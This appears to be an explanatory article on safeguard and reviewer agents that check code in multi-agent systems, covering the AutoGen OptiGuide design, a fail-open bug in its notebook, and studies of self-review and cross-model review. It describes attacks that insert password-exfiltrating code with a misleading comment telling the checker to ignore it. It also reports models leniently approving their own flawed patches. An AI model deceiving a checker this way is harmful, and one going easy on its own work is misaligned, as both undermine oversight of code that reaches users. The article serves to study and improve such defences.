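# Safeguard and reviewer agents in multi-agent code generation

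## What are safeguard and reviewer agents, and what are they meant to stop?

Safeguard agents and reviewer agents are language-model programs that check code written by other language-model programs. A safeguard agent checks only whether the code is safe, and its verdict decides whether the code may run or ship. A reviewer agent reads the code much as a human colleague would, checking for correctness, security or both, and either approves it or asks for changes.

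The case for safeguard and reviewer agents starts with the amount of code to review. In the developer survey *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 140 of 202 respondents agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with what coding agents produce, and 51% found it difficult to spot problems in code that looks plausible. Only 12% relied on another AI tool to review agent-written code, while 56% inspected the changes themselves.

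### The agents and their roles

A language model is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to interpret and generate natural language and code. On its own, it takes a prompt and returns a response. An agent is a language model with a role, instructions and often tools, and it works in a loop. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which the agent observes the current state, selects an action such as running a scanner or writing a patch, carries it out, and reasons about the result to choose the next step. The agent may repeat this loop many times before it produces a final result.

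A single agent can do a whole programming job, but a multi-agent system splits the job among several agents, which each have their own instructions and pass messages or share files. Bowers, Khapre and Kalita (2025) built a typical small team in *Analyzing Code Injection Attacks on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Development*. Their Coder receives a programming problem and writes a solution. A Reviewer must approve the solution before it reaches a tester, which writes its own test cases and runs the code against them. If the Reviewer or the tester objects, the Coder tries again, for up to three rounds of review and three of testing. Larger teams often add a coordinator that passes messages and decides which agent acts next, such as the Commander in the Safeguard design that came with AutoGen, an open-source framework for building multi-agent systems.

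When Bowers and colleagues' system reached its limit on testing rounds, it output the last version of the code. Engineers call this failing open, which means that code goes through when the check is inconclusive, whereas a system that fails closed would block it.

Reviewers also differ in what their instructions cover, so a reviewer's approval can mean different things in different papers. The reviewer in the Bowers team looked only for correctness. In *MACGen* (2026), a Security Advisor analyses a first draft, and the Coder then writes the actual program following a functional plan and a set of security guidelines. The Reviewer checks once for whether the program does its job and once for whether it meets the guidelines, and sends specific complaints back for revision.

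### Where a check can sit

An agent can check an action before code runs. OpenAI's coding agent Codex works inside a sandbox, a restricted part of the computer. According to OpenAI's documentation, when Codex needs to step outside the sandbox, a request for approval goes to a separate agent, which decides whether the action should run and gives a rationale. If the request is refused, Codex has to find a materially safer path or stop and ask the user. OpenAI calls the second agent a reviewer, but it acts as a Safeguard agent because it decides whether an action may go ahead. Such checks are now ordinary product features. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an automated check that lets safe actions proceed and blocks risky ones, instead of asking the user each time.

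A check before execution protects the machine the agents work on. It may rightly allow a program with a security hole, because running that program once in a sandbox harms nobody. The hole becomes dangerous when the program reaches users, which is a reason to check again before merging the change into the shared codebase. OpenAI reports on its alignment blog that an automatic reviewer reads every pull request (a proposal to merge a change) inside the company. The reviewer can search the whole repository and execute code, and OpenAI found that both abilities improved its results.

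Bowers and colleagues tried a third position, placing a security analysis agent at the very end, after the Coder and tester. They gave it only the final output and told it to look only for security concerns. An agent there can catch harmful code no matter when it was introduced. But the tester has already run the code by then, so code that does damage when run may already have done it.

### The idea they borrow

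Role separation, which gives the writing and the checking to different agents, copies a much older rule called separation of duties. *Separation of Duty (SOD)*, an entry in the glossary of the US standards institute NIST, defines it as the principle that no user should have enough privileges to misuse a system alone. For example, the person who authorises a paycheck should not also be able to prepare it. An organisation can enforce the rule by defining roles that nobody may hold together, or by applying it at the moment of access. The two-person rule is an example of the second method, since any authorised user may take the first step but a different one must take the second. SLSA's *Source*, part of a specification for securing the software supply chain, applies a version of the rule to code changes. At Level 4, it requires two trusted persons to agree to every change on a protected branch.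 Their approval has to cover the final revision, so any edit made during the review must be reviewed too.

Agents fit this rule only loosely. SLSA defines a trusted person as a human and puts authorised automation in a separate category, so a Reviewer agent does not count as one of the two people the rule requires. Code that a Coder agent uploads would need two human reviewers, unless the organisation had granted the automation an exception. More fundamentally, a Coder and a Reviewer, unlike two employees, may be the same model under different instructions. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026) warn in *SoK*, a review of 197 works on multi-agent security, that shared models, prompts or sources of evidence can make the behaviour of separate agents correlated. The Reviewer may then tend to miss the same flaws as the Coder.

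### Four dangers

The most common worry is the accidental vulnerability, an unintended flaw that an attacker could exploit. Suppose a Coder writes a search page that pastes whatever a visitor types straight into a database command. A visitor can then type a command instead of a search term and read the whole customer table. *MACGen* lists this flaw, missing input sanitisation, as something its reviewer should catch. Early code assistants produced many accidental vulnerabilities. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) recounts that Pearce and colleagues found roughly 40% of GitHub Copilot's completions vulnerable in security-relevant scenarios. That figure comes from an old model tested in situations chosen for their risk, so it does not indicate the error rate of current agents.

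A user may also ask for harmful software outright, such as a program that encrypts every file on an office network and displays a demand for payment. The resulting code can meet its specification, so a reviewer that only checks the code against the specification will find no errors, even though the request itself is harmful.

When an agent or input is compromised, the user's request is innocent and the harm comes from someone else. Bowers and colleagues simulated this on an ordinary programming exercise by inserting a function into the Coder's finished work that opens a file of passwords and uploads it to an outside address. An attacker doesn't need direct access to the code. Yang and colleagues describe attacks in which trusted agents pass along text from outside the system until it directs an agent that holds real privileges, even though each handover can look valid on its own.

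An information leak occurs when protected data reaches a person, agent or system that should not have it. A Coder that holds a database password for testing might copy it into a message to the tester, or into a log that a contractor can read. Yang and colleagues stress that confidentiality can fail during the work even when the final answer appears safe. They also stress that pieces of information that are each harmless to share can reveal a secret when combined.

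A good result against one of these dangers is weak evidence about the others, because the checker has to look in different places and faces different opposition. Accidental flaws are not disguised, but finding them takes technical knowledge and often a view of the surrounding program. For example, a reader can notice a missing permission check only by knowing that the permission should exist. Inserted malicious code may be technically much cruder, but its author can try to deceive the checker. In some of their attacks, Bowers and colleagues put a comment above the malicious function falsely claiming that the function was commented out and that the reader should ignore it. To catch a harmful request, the checker has to judge its purpose, which it can only guess at if it sees only the code. Many leaks happen in messages that an agent at the end of the pipeline never sees, and Yang and colleagues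 make the general point that a defence cannot reliably detect a failure outside its view.

The attacker's position also matters. Yang and colleagues distinguish four groups of attackers: those who control outside content, those who are authorised users, those who control a member agent, and those who control shared machinery such as the coordinator. A Safeguard agent that refuses dangerous requests from users may do nothing against the last group, who could rewrite the code after approval or forge the approval.

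### How to score a checker

Suppose a checker reads 50 unsafe programs and 50 safe ones. It flags 40 of the unsafe programs and 5 of the safe ones.

| | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe programs | 40 (true positives, TP) | 10 (false negatives, FN) |
| Safe programs | 5 (false positives, FP) | 45 (true negatives, TN) |

Recall is the share of unsafe items that the checker flags, TP/(TP+FN), here 40/50 or 0.80. The other 20% are misses. Precision is the share of flagged items that really are unsafe, TP/(TP+FP), which gives 40/45 or about 0.89. The false alarm rate is the share of safe items that the checker flags, FP/(FP+TN), or 5/50 = 0.10. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, a kind of average that stays close to the lower of the two:

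F1 = 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN) = 80/(80 + 5 + 10) ≈ 0.84

The meaning of an F1 of 0.84 depends on the test set. On this one, where half of the 100 programs are unsafe, a checker that flagged every program would score 100/(100 + 50 + 0), or about 0.67, so that score doesn't show that a checker can tell safe programs from unsafe ones. The mix of programs matters even more. If the same checker, with the same recall and false alarm rate, reviewed 1,000 programs of which only 20 were unsafe, it would catch 16 and raise 98 false alarms. Its precision would drop to 14% and its F1 to about 0.24. Studies often use balanced test sets, but real code is seldom half unsafe.

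Whether false alarms or missed problems matter more depends on where in the process the check happens. OpenAI accepted more missed problems in its pull-request reviewer in exchange for fewer false alarms, reasoning that people bypass a noisy tool. That tradeoff makes sense when a human still reads the code, but it is harder to defend for a Safeguard agent that is the last check before harmful code reaches a live system.

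Research on deliberate attacks usually reports the attack success rate instead, the share of attempts in which malicious code survives to the system's output. If the 50 unsafe programs above were all attacks, and the system blocked everything the checker flagged, the rate would be 10/50, or 20%. With a single check, the attack success rate equals one minus recall. This no longer holds in a revision loop, because a rejected program comes back and an attacker with continuing access can insert the code again. If a checker caught the insertion 80% of the time, independently in each of three rounds, and one approval were enough, the attacker would succeed with probability 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. Real rounds are unlikely to be independent, so this only illustrates how far the attack success rate can differ from one minus recall.

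The rate also depends on how success is defined. Bowers and colleagues define a successful attack as one where the injected code is in the output and then executes in production, but they count how often the malicious function remains in the output. That is a reasonable proxy for a failed check, but it overstates the harm whenever the remaining function never runs.

### How much evidence there is

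Security was a side issue for most of the short history of multi-agent code generation. *LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems for Code Generation* (Rasheed, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 114 studies gathered between June and November 2025, of which 74 were peer-reviewed and the rest were technical reports, blog posts and similar sources. Eleven studies (9.65%) reported any security-related challenge. Four raised privacy, three raised vulnerabilities in the code, three raised attacks and three raised data leakage, with some studies counted in more than one category.

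Even the count of eleven studies overstates what is known about Safeguard agents, since a study can report a privacy concern without testing a defence. Benchmark choice is a better measure. Of the 52 studies that used a benchmark, 29 used HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems with unit tests that check whether the code works. The review found only two security benchmarks, RedCode and LLMSecEval, each used by one study. A program can pass every HumanEval test and still contain the database vulnerability described above. The most common remedy for security problems was to run the code in an isolated environment, which limits the damage without anyone having to judge whether the code is safe.

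The models in those studies are also old. GPT-4 appears in 17 and GPT-3.5 in 15, more than any others, and both are far weaker than the models that write and review code now. Research on the security of multi-agent systems has grown a good deal since, as the 197 works in the review by Yang and colleagues suggest. But they still list as an open problem separating the effects of agents interacting from weaknesses that a single agent would have anyway. To do this for a Safeguard agent, researchers would need to run the same Coder on the same tasks with and without it, keeping everything else fixed.

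## How does the Writer, Safeguard and Commander design work, and what did its test show?

In a related 2023 test, AutoGen compared a single agent that both wrote and checked code with a design that moved the checking to a separate Safeguard agent. The separate Safeguard was better at identifying unsafe code with both models tested. This was a new role for the safeguard. In OptiGuide, the system that AutoGen rebuilt, its main job was to catch mistakes.

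### From catching mistakes to catching harm

*Large Language Models for Supply Chain Optimization* (Li, Mellou and colleagues, July 2023) introduced OptiGuide, which lets planners ask questions in plain English about a supply chain plan. The plan comes from an optimisation solver, software that finds the cheapest solution satisfying a set of constraints. A language model turns the planner's question into a few lines of code, the solver runs again with those lines added, and the model puts the result into words. Microsoft deployed the system with GPT-4 for the planners who assign servers to its Azure data centres.

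The safeguard in this first version was a form of quality control that checked whether the code was valid. If it found a mistake, it stopped the operation and either started a new attempt with a proposed fix or gave the user an error message. It still missed some mistakes, and Li and colleagues list code that runs smoothly but is completely wrong among the system's limitations. Their evaluation also measured correctness. With GPT-4, OptiGuide averaged 93% accuracy across five scenarios when the prompt contained examples similar to the test question, and reached 84% at best when the examples came from other kinds of question.

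OptiGuide's privacy protection relied on its layout rather than the safeguard's judgement. Li and colleagues kept the company's data in the solver or a database and write that the model never receives it. That claim is too strong, because their workflow sends the solver's output logs back to the model so it can write the answer. A log containing the total cost or a shipping plan may be as sensitive as the input data.

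*AutoGen* (Wu, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) rebuilt OptiGuide with three agents. The Writer writes the code and later explains the results. The Commander passes messages, runs the code, handles any errors that appear when it runs, and stores the user's earlier questions. The Safeguard now looks for code that leaks information or does something malicious.

In this application, Wu and colleagues mostly measured convenience. The core workflow shrank from over 430 lines of code to 100. One expert programmer tried ten questions on the new OptiGuide and on ChatGPT's Code Interpreter. Each answered eight correctly, but OptiGuide took about a minute and a half per question, while Code Interpreter took more than four and a half minutes. Only one experiment, described below, tested the Safeguard.

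### One question from start to finish

Both papers use the example of a coffee company that buys beans from three suppliers, roasts them at two roasteries and sells the coffee at three cafés. A user asks, "What if we prohibit shipping from supplier 1 to roastery 2?"

The Commander receives the question and passes it to the Writer. The supply chain program already exists, so the Writer only has to add a constraint that sets the quantity shipped on that route to zero. Li and colleagues point out that raising the route's shipping cost to ten billion has the same effect, since the solver will then avoid the route. A checker therefore can't just compare the Writer's code with a stored answer.

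Next, the Commander sends the code to the Safeguard. If the Safeguard clears it, the Commander runs it and returns the result to the Writer, who explains how much the ban would add to the total cost. The Commander passes this explanation to the user. If the Safeguard objects, or the code crashes, the Commander sends the problem back to the Writer with debugging information. This repeats until the user has an answer or time runs out.

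The Safeguard acts only in the middle of this sequence, so it has to spot a leak from the code alone, before there is any output. It doesn't check what goes into the Writer's prompt or see the result before the user does.

Wu and colleagues also claim that giving the agents separate roles isolates each agent's memory, which prevents "shortcuts and hallucinations". Yet they say the Commander shares its memory of the user's questions with the other agents. Both can be true if the Safeguard sees the conversation with the user but not the Writer's reasoning. But they don't specify exactly what each agent sees, and they didn't test isolation separately from the rest of the design.

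### What the published code does

AG2, an offshoot of AutoGen, publishes a working version of OptiGuide as a notebook, a document that combines code with explanations. In this version, the Safeguard receives a prompt containing the Writer's snippet and must judge whether the code is safe to run, meaning that it isn't malicious code that would break security or privacy. The Safeguard must answer with one word, SAFE or DANGER.

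An older copy, AG2's *OptiGuide with Nested Chats in AutoGen*, includes the printed output of a complete run. In that run, the Safeguard receives only the one-line ban and a comment with a filename, not the user's question or the Writer's explanation. This is stricter isolation than Wu and colleagues describe. The Writer can persuade the Safeguard to approve bad code only through comments in the code, but the Safeguard can't tell whether the code does what the user asked for.

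The Writer and Safeguard otherwise differ only in the messages they receive. They use the same model settings and start from the framework's default instructions, which are for solving general problems by writing code. The notebook prepares standing instructions for the Safeguard but never passes them to it, and it gives the Writer none.

An ordinary line of Python then acts on the verdict. It searches the Safeguard's reply for the word DANGER in capitals and, if the word is missing, treats the code as cleared. This produces some odd results:

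| Safeguard's reply | What the notebook does |
|---|---|
| SAFE | Runs the program |
| DANGER | Sends the Writer back to try again |
| UNSAFE | Runs the program |
| danger | Runs the program |
| I cannot assess this code | Runs the program |
| SAFE, no DANGER found | Sends the Writer back to try again |

The gate fails open because it counts an unclear answer as approval. A capable model will usually follow a one-word instruction, but the exceptions matter because a model may well refuse or add a warning when the code looks suspicious. A simple fix is to run the program only if the reply is exactly SAFE and treat everything else as a rejection. A garbled reply would then lead to one more attempt.

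A clear DANGER verdict, by contrast, blocks the code from running. The notebook allows three retries, so the Writer can submit up to four versions, and if the Safeguard rejects them all, the user gets an apology instead of an answer. Because the Safeguard gives only a one-word verdict, the message sent back to the Writer contains no reason for the rejection, and it wrongly describes the problem as an error that occurred while running the code. If the code does crash, the notebook doesn't retry, although in the design by Wu and colleagues a crash should also send the problem back to the Writer.

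After the Safeguard clears the program, the notebook runs it with Python's `exec` function, which executes text as code. The main control is a 60-second time limit, although AG2 describes this as a controlled environment. The program runs in the same process as the notebook and gets a copy of the notebook's variables, including the model settings that hold the user's OpenAI key. A malicious program that got past the Safeguard could read the key and send it elsewhere.

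A sandbox without the key would limit that damage regardless of what the Safeguard decided. AG2 also offers safeguards that the framework applies to messages according to a written policy, so this enforcement happens outside the checking agent.

### The approved code never runs

In AG2's notebook, the Safeguard's approval doesn't help, because the code it approves is not the code that runs. The cause is a reused variable name. The notebook first downloads the coffee company's program and stores the text as `code`. Later, the function that consults the Safeguard extracts the Writer's snippet and also calls it `code`. In Python, a name assigned inside a function normally exists only within that function, so when the next function acts on the verdict, `code` means the downloaded program again. The notebook inserts the whole program into a copy of that program, where the new constraint should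 go, and runs the result, so the Writer's line never reaches the solver.

The printed run, dated 25 February 2024, confirms the error. The Safeguard answers SAFE to the one-line ban, and the solver then runs four times. The original program solves the problem twice, once before the place for new constraints and once after it, so a program with a second copy inside it solves the problem four times. Each run has 11 constraints, the same number as the original program, but the ban would have added a twelfth. The cost is 2,470 every time, and the Writer tells the user that this is the cost with the ban in place.

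Working through the listed prices by hand gives a minimum cost of 2,470 without the ban and 2,760 with it. The correct answer to the user's question about the ban's cost was therefore an increase of 290, or almost 12%. The Writer might have detected a problem if it had been given the original cost. Its instructions in the notebook are to compare the new result with the original one, but the user's question appears where the original result should be. A comment in the code marks this part as unfinished.

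The same error appears in AutoGen's version 0.2.37, which has the same code and printed run, and in AG2's current notebook, which keeps the faulty lines but now lists GPT-5 as its model. A stronger model wouldn't fix the error, because the Safeguard's verdict on the ban was correct and the surrounding program mishandled it.

One effect is that a malicious snippet from the Writer wouldn't run even if the Safeguard cleared it. The notebook instead runs a program from a public repository, which it downloads afresh each time, and the Safeguard never reviews that program. Anyone who could alter the file could run code on the user's machine, even though the Safeguard had only marked the Writer's snippet SAFE. A developer who noticed the wrong answers and corrected the variable would remove this accidental protection, and the fail-open rule and the exposed key would then matter for any code the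 Writer produced.

SLSA addresses the same problem among human reviewers by requiring that approval cover the final revision of a change. The notebook could insert the Writer's lines into the full program, show that text to the Safeguard, and then execute exactly the same text. The notebook is a later teaching example, so its bug isn't evidence about the code used in the 2023 test.

### The test of separate agents

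Wu and colleagues tested the design with an ablation, an experiment that removes or merges part of a system to find out what that part contributes. Using 100 coding tasks, half of them safe and half unsafe, they compared a single agent that both wrote the code and did the safeguard's job with a version that gave those jobs to separate agents. Separating the jobs raised the F1 score for identifying unsafe code by 8% with GPT-4 and by 35% with GPT-3.5-turbo, an older and weaker model.

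These models identified unsafe code better on these tasks when one agent's only job was to check for it. Wu and colleagues present this as evidence that the multi-agent design is necessary, which is a stronger claim than the result supports. The reason for the gain isn't clear. Splitting the jobs gives the checker a simpler prompt and its own call to the model, and it may also hide the Writer's reasoning. Any of these could have produced the gain. Later tests of independent review look more closely at what a fresh reader adds.

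The comparison also had no version without any check, so it can't show how much unsafe code a Safeguard stops, only how two ways of checking compare.

Some of the gain with GPT-3.5-turbo reflects the single agent's poor starting score. F1 can't exceed 1, so if using separate agents raised the score by 35%, the single agent scored at most 0.74, or at most 0.65 if the gain is in percentage points. Flagging every program would have scored 0.67.

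An F1 gain also doesn't reveal whether the Safeguard missed fewer unsafe programs or raised fewer false alarms. Compare the imaginary checker from the previous section, here called A, with a second one that reads the same 50 unsafe and 50 safe programs:

| | Checker A | Checker B |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe programs caught | 40 | 45 |
| Unsafe programs missed | 10 | 5 |
| False alarms | 5 | 12 |
| F1 score | 80/95 ≈ 0.84 | 90/107 ≈ 0.84 |

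The checkers have the same score, but Checker B misses half as many unsafe programs, so it is the better choice if one bad program could wipe a company's database. It also blocks almost a quarter of safe programs, so planners who ask harmless questions all day would soon want to switch it off.

The two checkers no longer tie when unsafe code is rare. With 20 unsafe programs in 1,000, Checker A's F1 fell to about 0.24. Checker B, at its own recall and false alarm rate, would catch 18 of the 20 but raise about 235 false alarms. Its F1 would fall to about 0.13. Most questions about a supply chain are presumably harmless, so a test set that is half unsafe gives a poor idea of how often the Safeguard would interrupt ordinary work.

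The number of tasks also matters, especially for the smaller gain. If a checker went from catching 40 unsafe programs with 5 false alarms to catching 44 with 2, its F1 would rise from 0.84 to 0.92. That is about the size of the GPT-4 gain, and it takes only seven changed verdicts out of 100. A different set of 100 tasks could easily have produced a noticeably larger or smaller difference.

Wu and colleagues also wrote the unsafe tasks for the test, but they describe no attempt to disguise the code or mislead the Safeguard, as Bowers and colleagues later did to a checker with a false comment. A Safeguard that recognises an obvious request to leak data may still miss a carefully hidden leak. Microsoft's *OptiGuide* project page lists adversarial vulnerabilities among the problems that can arise despite its safeguards.

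Finally, the score counts verdicts, which are only one step in the workflow. After a rejection, the Writer tries again, and the new version may be safe, or just as harmful but harder to recognise. A false alarm may delay the answer by a few seconds if the next attempt succeeds, or leave the user without an answer if it doesn't. To measure harm prevented, researchers would have to follow each task to its end and record which code ran and what it did.

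### Why GPT-4 gained less

The gain was smaller with GPT-4 partly because a better single agent leaves less room for a second agent to improve on it. The single GPT-4 agent could have scored as high as 0.92 and still gained 8%, but the single GPT-3.5-turbo agent must have scored much lower to gain 35%.

GPT-4 was probably also better at doing two jobs at once. The single agent had to answer the user's question with working code and also judge whether that code was safe, and these goals conflict when the question calls for something unsafe. Wu and colleagues observed that GPT-4 generally followed instructions better than GPT-3.5-turbo. Giving the safety check to a separate agent helps less when the model can already follow both instructions. This explanation fits the result, but the ablation didn't test it.

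If it is right, the benefit from simpler instructions should be smaller still for current models, which follow long instructions far better than GPT-4 did in 2023. But two models are too few to establish a trend, and the other benefits of separation may not shrink too. If the Safeguard helps because it hasn't seen the Writer's reasoning, for example, it could remain useful however well the model follows instructions.

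A small gain in F1 can also be worth having. Suppose a single agent catches 46 of 50 unsafe programs and a separate Safeguard catches 48, both with no false alarms. F1 rises only from 0.96 to 0.98, but the number of missed unsafe programs halves, from four to two. Whether that justifies an extra model call per program depends on how much damage an unsafe program could do where it runs.

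## Does a separate checker find more than a model checking its own work?

A separate checker can find more than a model reviewing its own work, but how much more depends on how the checker differs from the model that wrote the code. Models recognise many of their own security flaws when asked to look for them. Reviewing in a new conversation makes them less lenient, although experiments with planted errors haven't shown a significant gain in the number found. Using a different model helps most when it is a better reviewer than the one that wrote the code.

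### Four ways to separate the checker

The smallest change is to give the same model, in the same conversation, a new role prompt to act as a reviewer. Finding faults then becomes its only task, which is one possible reason for the gain in the AutoGen ablation.

A fresh context is a new conversation that contains the code but not the messages that led to it. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, argues that those messages anchor the model, meaning that its early judgements bias its later ones. A model that has just explained why a design is sound tends to defend it when asked to review it. Length may matter too, because models use long inputs less reliably. A working session can run past 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), while a review of the finished code needs about 5,000.

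A fresh context doesn't change what the model learned in training. If a model never learned that a certain function is dangerous, it will probably overlook that function in every conversation. Using a different model is supposed to fix this. GitHub gave that reason for running Rubber Duck, an experimental reviewer in its Copilot command-line tool, on a model from a different family than the main agent's.

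The checker can also have different information, such as test results or a document the Coder never read. If the Coder relied on an outdated description of a payment service, a Reviewer that reads the same description will probably approve the code, even if different companies trained the two models.

Real systems usually change several of these at once. The Safeguard in AG2's notebook has a fresh context and much less information than the Writer, but runs on the same model. Most experiments also change several things at once, which makes it hard to say which change produced a result.

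### Models recognise flaws they have just written

*Broken by Default* (Blain and Noiseux, 2026) tested whether models can spot vulnerabilities in their own code. Five models were given 50 programming tasks each, and the 250 programs were analysed with Z3, a solver that searches for an input satisfying a set of mathematical conditions, in this case the conditions for triggering a flaw. In a typical case, a C program reserves memory for n whole numbers by multiplying n by the size of one number. If n is large enough, the product overflows and wraps round to a small value, so the program reserves too little memory and then writes past the end of it.

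Z3 proved that 90 of the programs were vulnerable. Blain and Noiseux returned each one to the model that had written it and asked for a security review. One review timed out, and the models recognised 70 of the other 89 programs as vulnerable (78.7%). GPT-4o recognised the smallest share, 12 of 18, while Mistral Large recognised all 17 of its programs.

Telling the same models in advance to follow security best practice and guard against overflow reduced the share of programs with a vulnerability only from 64.8% to 60.8%. So the models could often recognize a flaw that they failed to avoid while writing the code. This is a good reason to include a separate review step even when the Coder and Reviewer are the same model.

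The test doesn't show how useful such a review would be in practice, because every program in it was vulnerable. A model that called all code vulnerable would have scored 89 out of 89, and Mistral Large could have got its perfect score that way. Without safe programs, the test couldn't measure the false alarm rate. Blain and Noiseux also didn't ask the models to repair the code, and they didn't compare self-review with review by another model.

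The paper contrasts the 78.7% of vulnerable programs that a reviewer recognised with the 55.8% of programs in a larger set of 3,500 that were vulnerable, and calls the difference an asymmetry between writing and reviewing. These are percentages of different things, so subtracting one from the other is meaningless. The comparison with the security instructions is better evidence. The models are also old. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were the weakest reviewers here, and current models are far better at both writing and reviewing code.

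### A fresh context makes the reviewer less lenient

In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of context by keeping the code the same and changing only where it appeared. In one version, a model wrote a patch for a real software project and rated it in the same reply. In another, the model rated the patch in its next reply. In the baseline, it rated the patch in a new conversation, where the patch was presented as something the user had supplied.

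The models judged their own patches more favourably when the patches appeared as their own earlier output, and bad patches benefited most. Khullar and colleagues measured how well the ratings separated patches that passed the project's tests from those that failed, using AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen broken one. AUROC was 0.99 when the rating came in a new conversation, 0.92 when it came one turn after the patch, and 0.89 when it came in the same reply. In one of their security tests, where comments hidden in the project had led the model to write insecure code, the model was five times as likely to approve the patch when it appeared as its own work.

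Telling a model in a new conversation that it had written the patch made little difference to its ratings, which typically stayed within half a point out of ten. Letting the model reason for longer didn't reliably remove the bias. The leniency seems to come from the conversation in which the model wrote the code, so a developer can avoid most of it by copying the code into a new conversation.

The bias is also easy to miss in testing. When Khullar and colleagues gave a model patches written by another model, it separated good patches from bad almost perfectly, even in the formats where it had been lenient with its own. A developer who tests a self-reviewing agent on a stored set of examples would therefore overestimate how well it reviews its own code.

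Earlier models had a similar weakness. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) placed identical errors either in a user's message or in the model's own reply, and counted how often the model still reached the right answer. Across 14 open models without reasoning training, that rate was 64.5% lower on average when the error was in the model's own reply. Adding the word "Wait" after the error removed most of the gap, so the models were already able to correct these errors.

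But Tsui planted those errors, and most were easy for the models to recognise. When the models were shown real mistakes they had made on maths and factual questions, presented as someone else's, they caught only 4.3% to 10.8%, far below the 78.7% in Blain and Noiseux's test. The tasks differ in many ways, but one likely reason is that Blain and Noiseux told the models to look for security flaws, whereas Tsui's models simply received a message with a mistake in it.

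### Does a fresh context find more errors?

Rating a piece of code is easier than searching it for unknown defects, which Song tested in March 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote ten Python modules, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts in Korean, then planted five errors in each, for 150 in total. The errors included wrong facts, contradictions and missing parts. For example, one function counted Saturdays as business days, and one script credited a technical standard to the wrong company. These are general defects, and only a third of the material is code, so the results bear only indirectly on vulnerabilities.

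Opus 4.6 reviewed every piece three times under each of four conditions. The scores below are averages, in per cent.

| Review by the same model | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh session, finished work only | 31.5 | 27.1 | 28.6 |
| Same session, one review | 26.2 | 28.3 | 27.1 |
| Fresh session, with the original request | 27.4 | 21.8 | 23.8 |
| Same session, second review | 21.0 | 22.7 | 21.7 |

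The fresh session scored 1.5 points higher than a single review in the same session, which isn't a significant difference (p = 0.26). It found slightly fewer of the planted errors but raised fewer false alarms.

Song had originally reported a clear advantage for the fresh session, based on testing only the first of the three runs. The fresh session scored 37.2% in that run, but 25.0% and 23.7% in the other two. An audit then found that, for one run of the same-session review, 92% of the descriptions of errors appeared word for word in the script that had created the result files. Song couldn't confirm that they came from the model and excluded the run. With it included, the fresh session's advantage would have remained significant (p = 0.043). The other records from this experiment also lack the model's raw output, so nobody can check them fully.

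A review in a fresh session did better than a second review in the same session (p = 0.004), the one result that remained significant after the correction. Language may have contributed to this difference, because the fresh sessions mostly answered in English and the others in Korean, and the scoring program compared their wording with Korean descriptions.

These results are consistent with those of Khullar and colleagues, because a model can be lenient about code it is asked to rate without being worse at searching for defects. A Safeguard agent's answer of SAFE or DANGER is closer to a rating, so a fresh context probably matters more for it than for a Reviewer that lists problems.

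### More rounds bring more false alarms

A second fresh review might find what the first missed. Song (2026) tested this on the same 30 pieces of work in *More Rounds, More Noise*. After the first review, the reviewer wrote questions, a separate session answered them in the role of the author, and a new reviewer read the work with the questions and answers.

The extra round raised recall from 53% to 61%, but false positives rose from 5.23 to 8.47 per piece, and F1 fell from 0.376 to 0.303. These scores are higher than in the earlier experiment because Song changed the scoring program. The second round added about nine false positives for each new planted error it found. Song argues that the reviewer, told to find new errors, invents some when the obvious ones are gone. Some reviewers also started criticising the author's answers instead of the work.

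A second reviewer that saw only the work, with no questions or answers, had the highest recall at 62% and the lowest F1 at 0.263. F1 was low partly because Song counted duplicates against precision when both reviewers found the same error, although a real system could merge the two reports. Without duplicates, precision still falls from about 34% for one review to 24% for two. Some false positives may also be real errors, since the scoring program counted any correct finding other than a planted error as false.

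The extra 8 points of recall may still justify another round where a missed flaw would be costly.

### When a different model helps

In the follow-up *When Does a Second Model Help?*, Song (2026) added reviewers from other companies in October. GPT-5.4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash reviewed the 30 pieces, with and without the original request. Together with the March reviews, this made 900 sessions under ten conditions. Song excluded the 30 sessions of the doubtful run and 14 in which the reviewing model crashed, timed out or returned unusable output, leaving 856. The follow-up also states that the extra round described above brought no gain in recall, which contradicts the original figures.

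No outside model was significantly better than Opus 4.6 in a fresh session. GPT-5.4 scored highest, with an F1 of 32.3% against 28.6% for Opus 4.6, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, the cheapest, scored 24.0%. On the ten code modules, Opus 4.6 scored higher than every outside model, with 40.7% against 37.2% for GPT-5.4.

One review by Opus 4.6 and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85 of the 150 errors (56.7%), while two reviews by Opus 4.6 found 64 (42.7%). The 14-point difference is statistically significant, with a 95% confidence interval of 6.7 to 22 points.

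The mixed pair may have found more errors than the two Opus reviews because GPT-5.4 was the better reviewer, rather than because each model catches errors the other misses. On its own, GPT-5.4 found 64 errors in that run, as many as the two Opus reviews combined. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 are a fairer comparison. On the 29 pieces where all the sessions worked, the mixed pair found 82 of 145 errors and two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76, a gap of 4 percentage points that isn't significant. These totals also leave out false alarms, and a system that acts on both reviews also gets the false alarms of both.

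Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, found a stronger effect of reviewer quality. They had Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 solve 116 programming problems, then review their own and each other's solutions. Each review was a separate call, and the reviewer couldn't run the code. The table gives the share of solutions that passed hidden tests, along with how many the reviewer fixed and how many it broke.

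| Writer | No review | Reviewed by Opus 4.7 | Reviewed by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% (3 fixed, 3 broken) | 82.8% (3 fixed, 13 broken) |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% (26 fixed, 5 broken) | 84.5% (21 fixed, 6 broken) |

Using a different model as the reviewer did not always help. When Opus 4.7, the stronger writer, reviewed GPT-5.5's solutions, the net gain was 21 solutions, but GPT-5.5's reviews made Opus 4.7's results worse. GPT-5.5 got most of the same benefit by reviewing its own work, for a net gain of 15.

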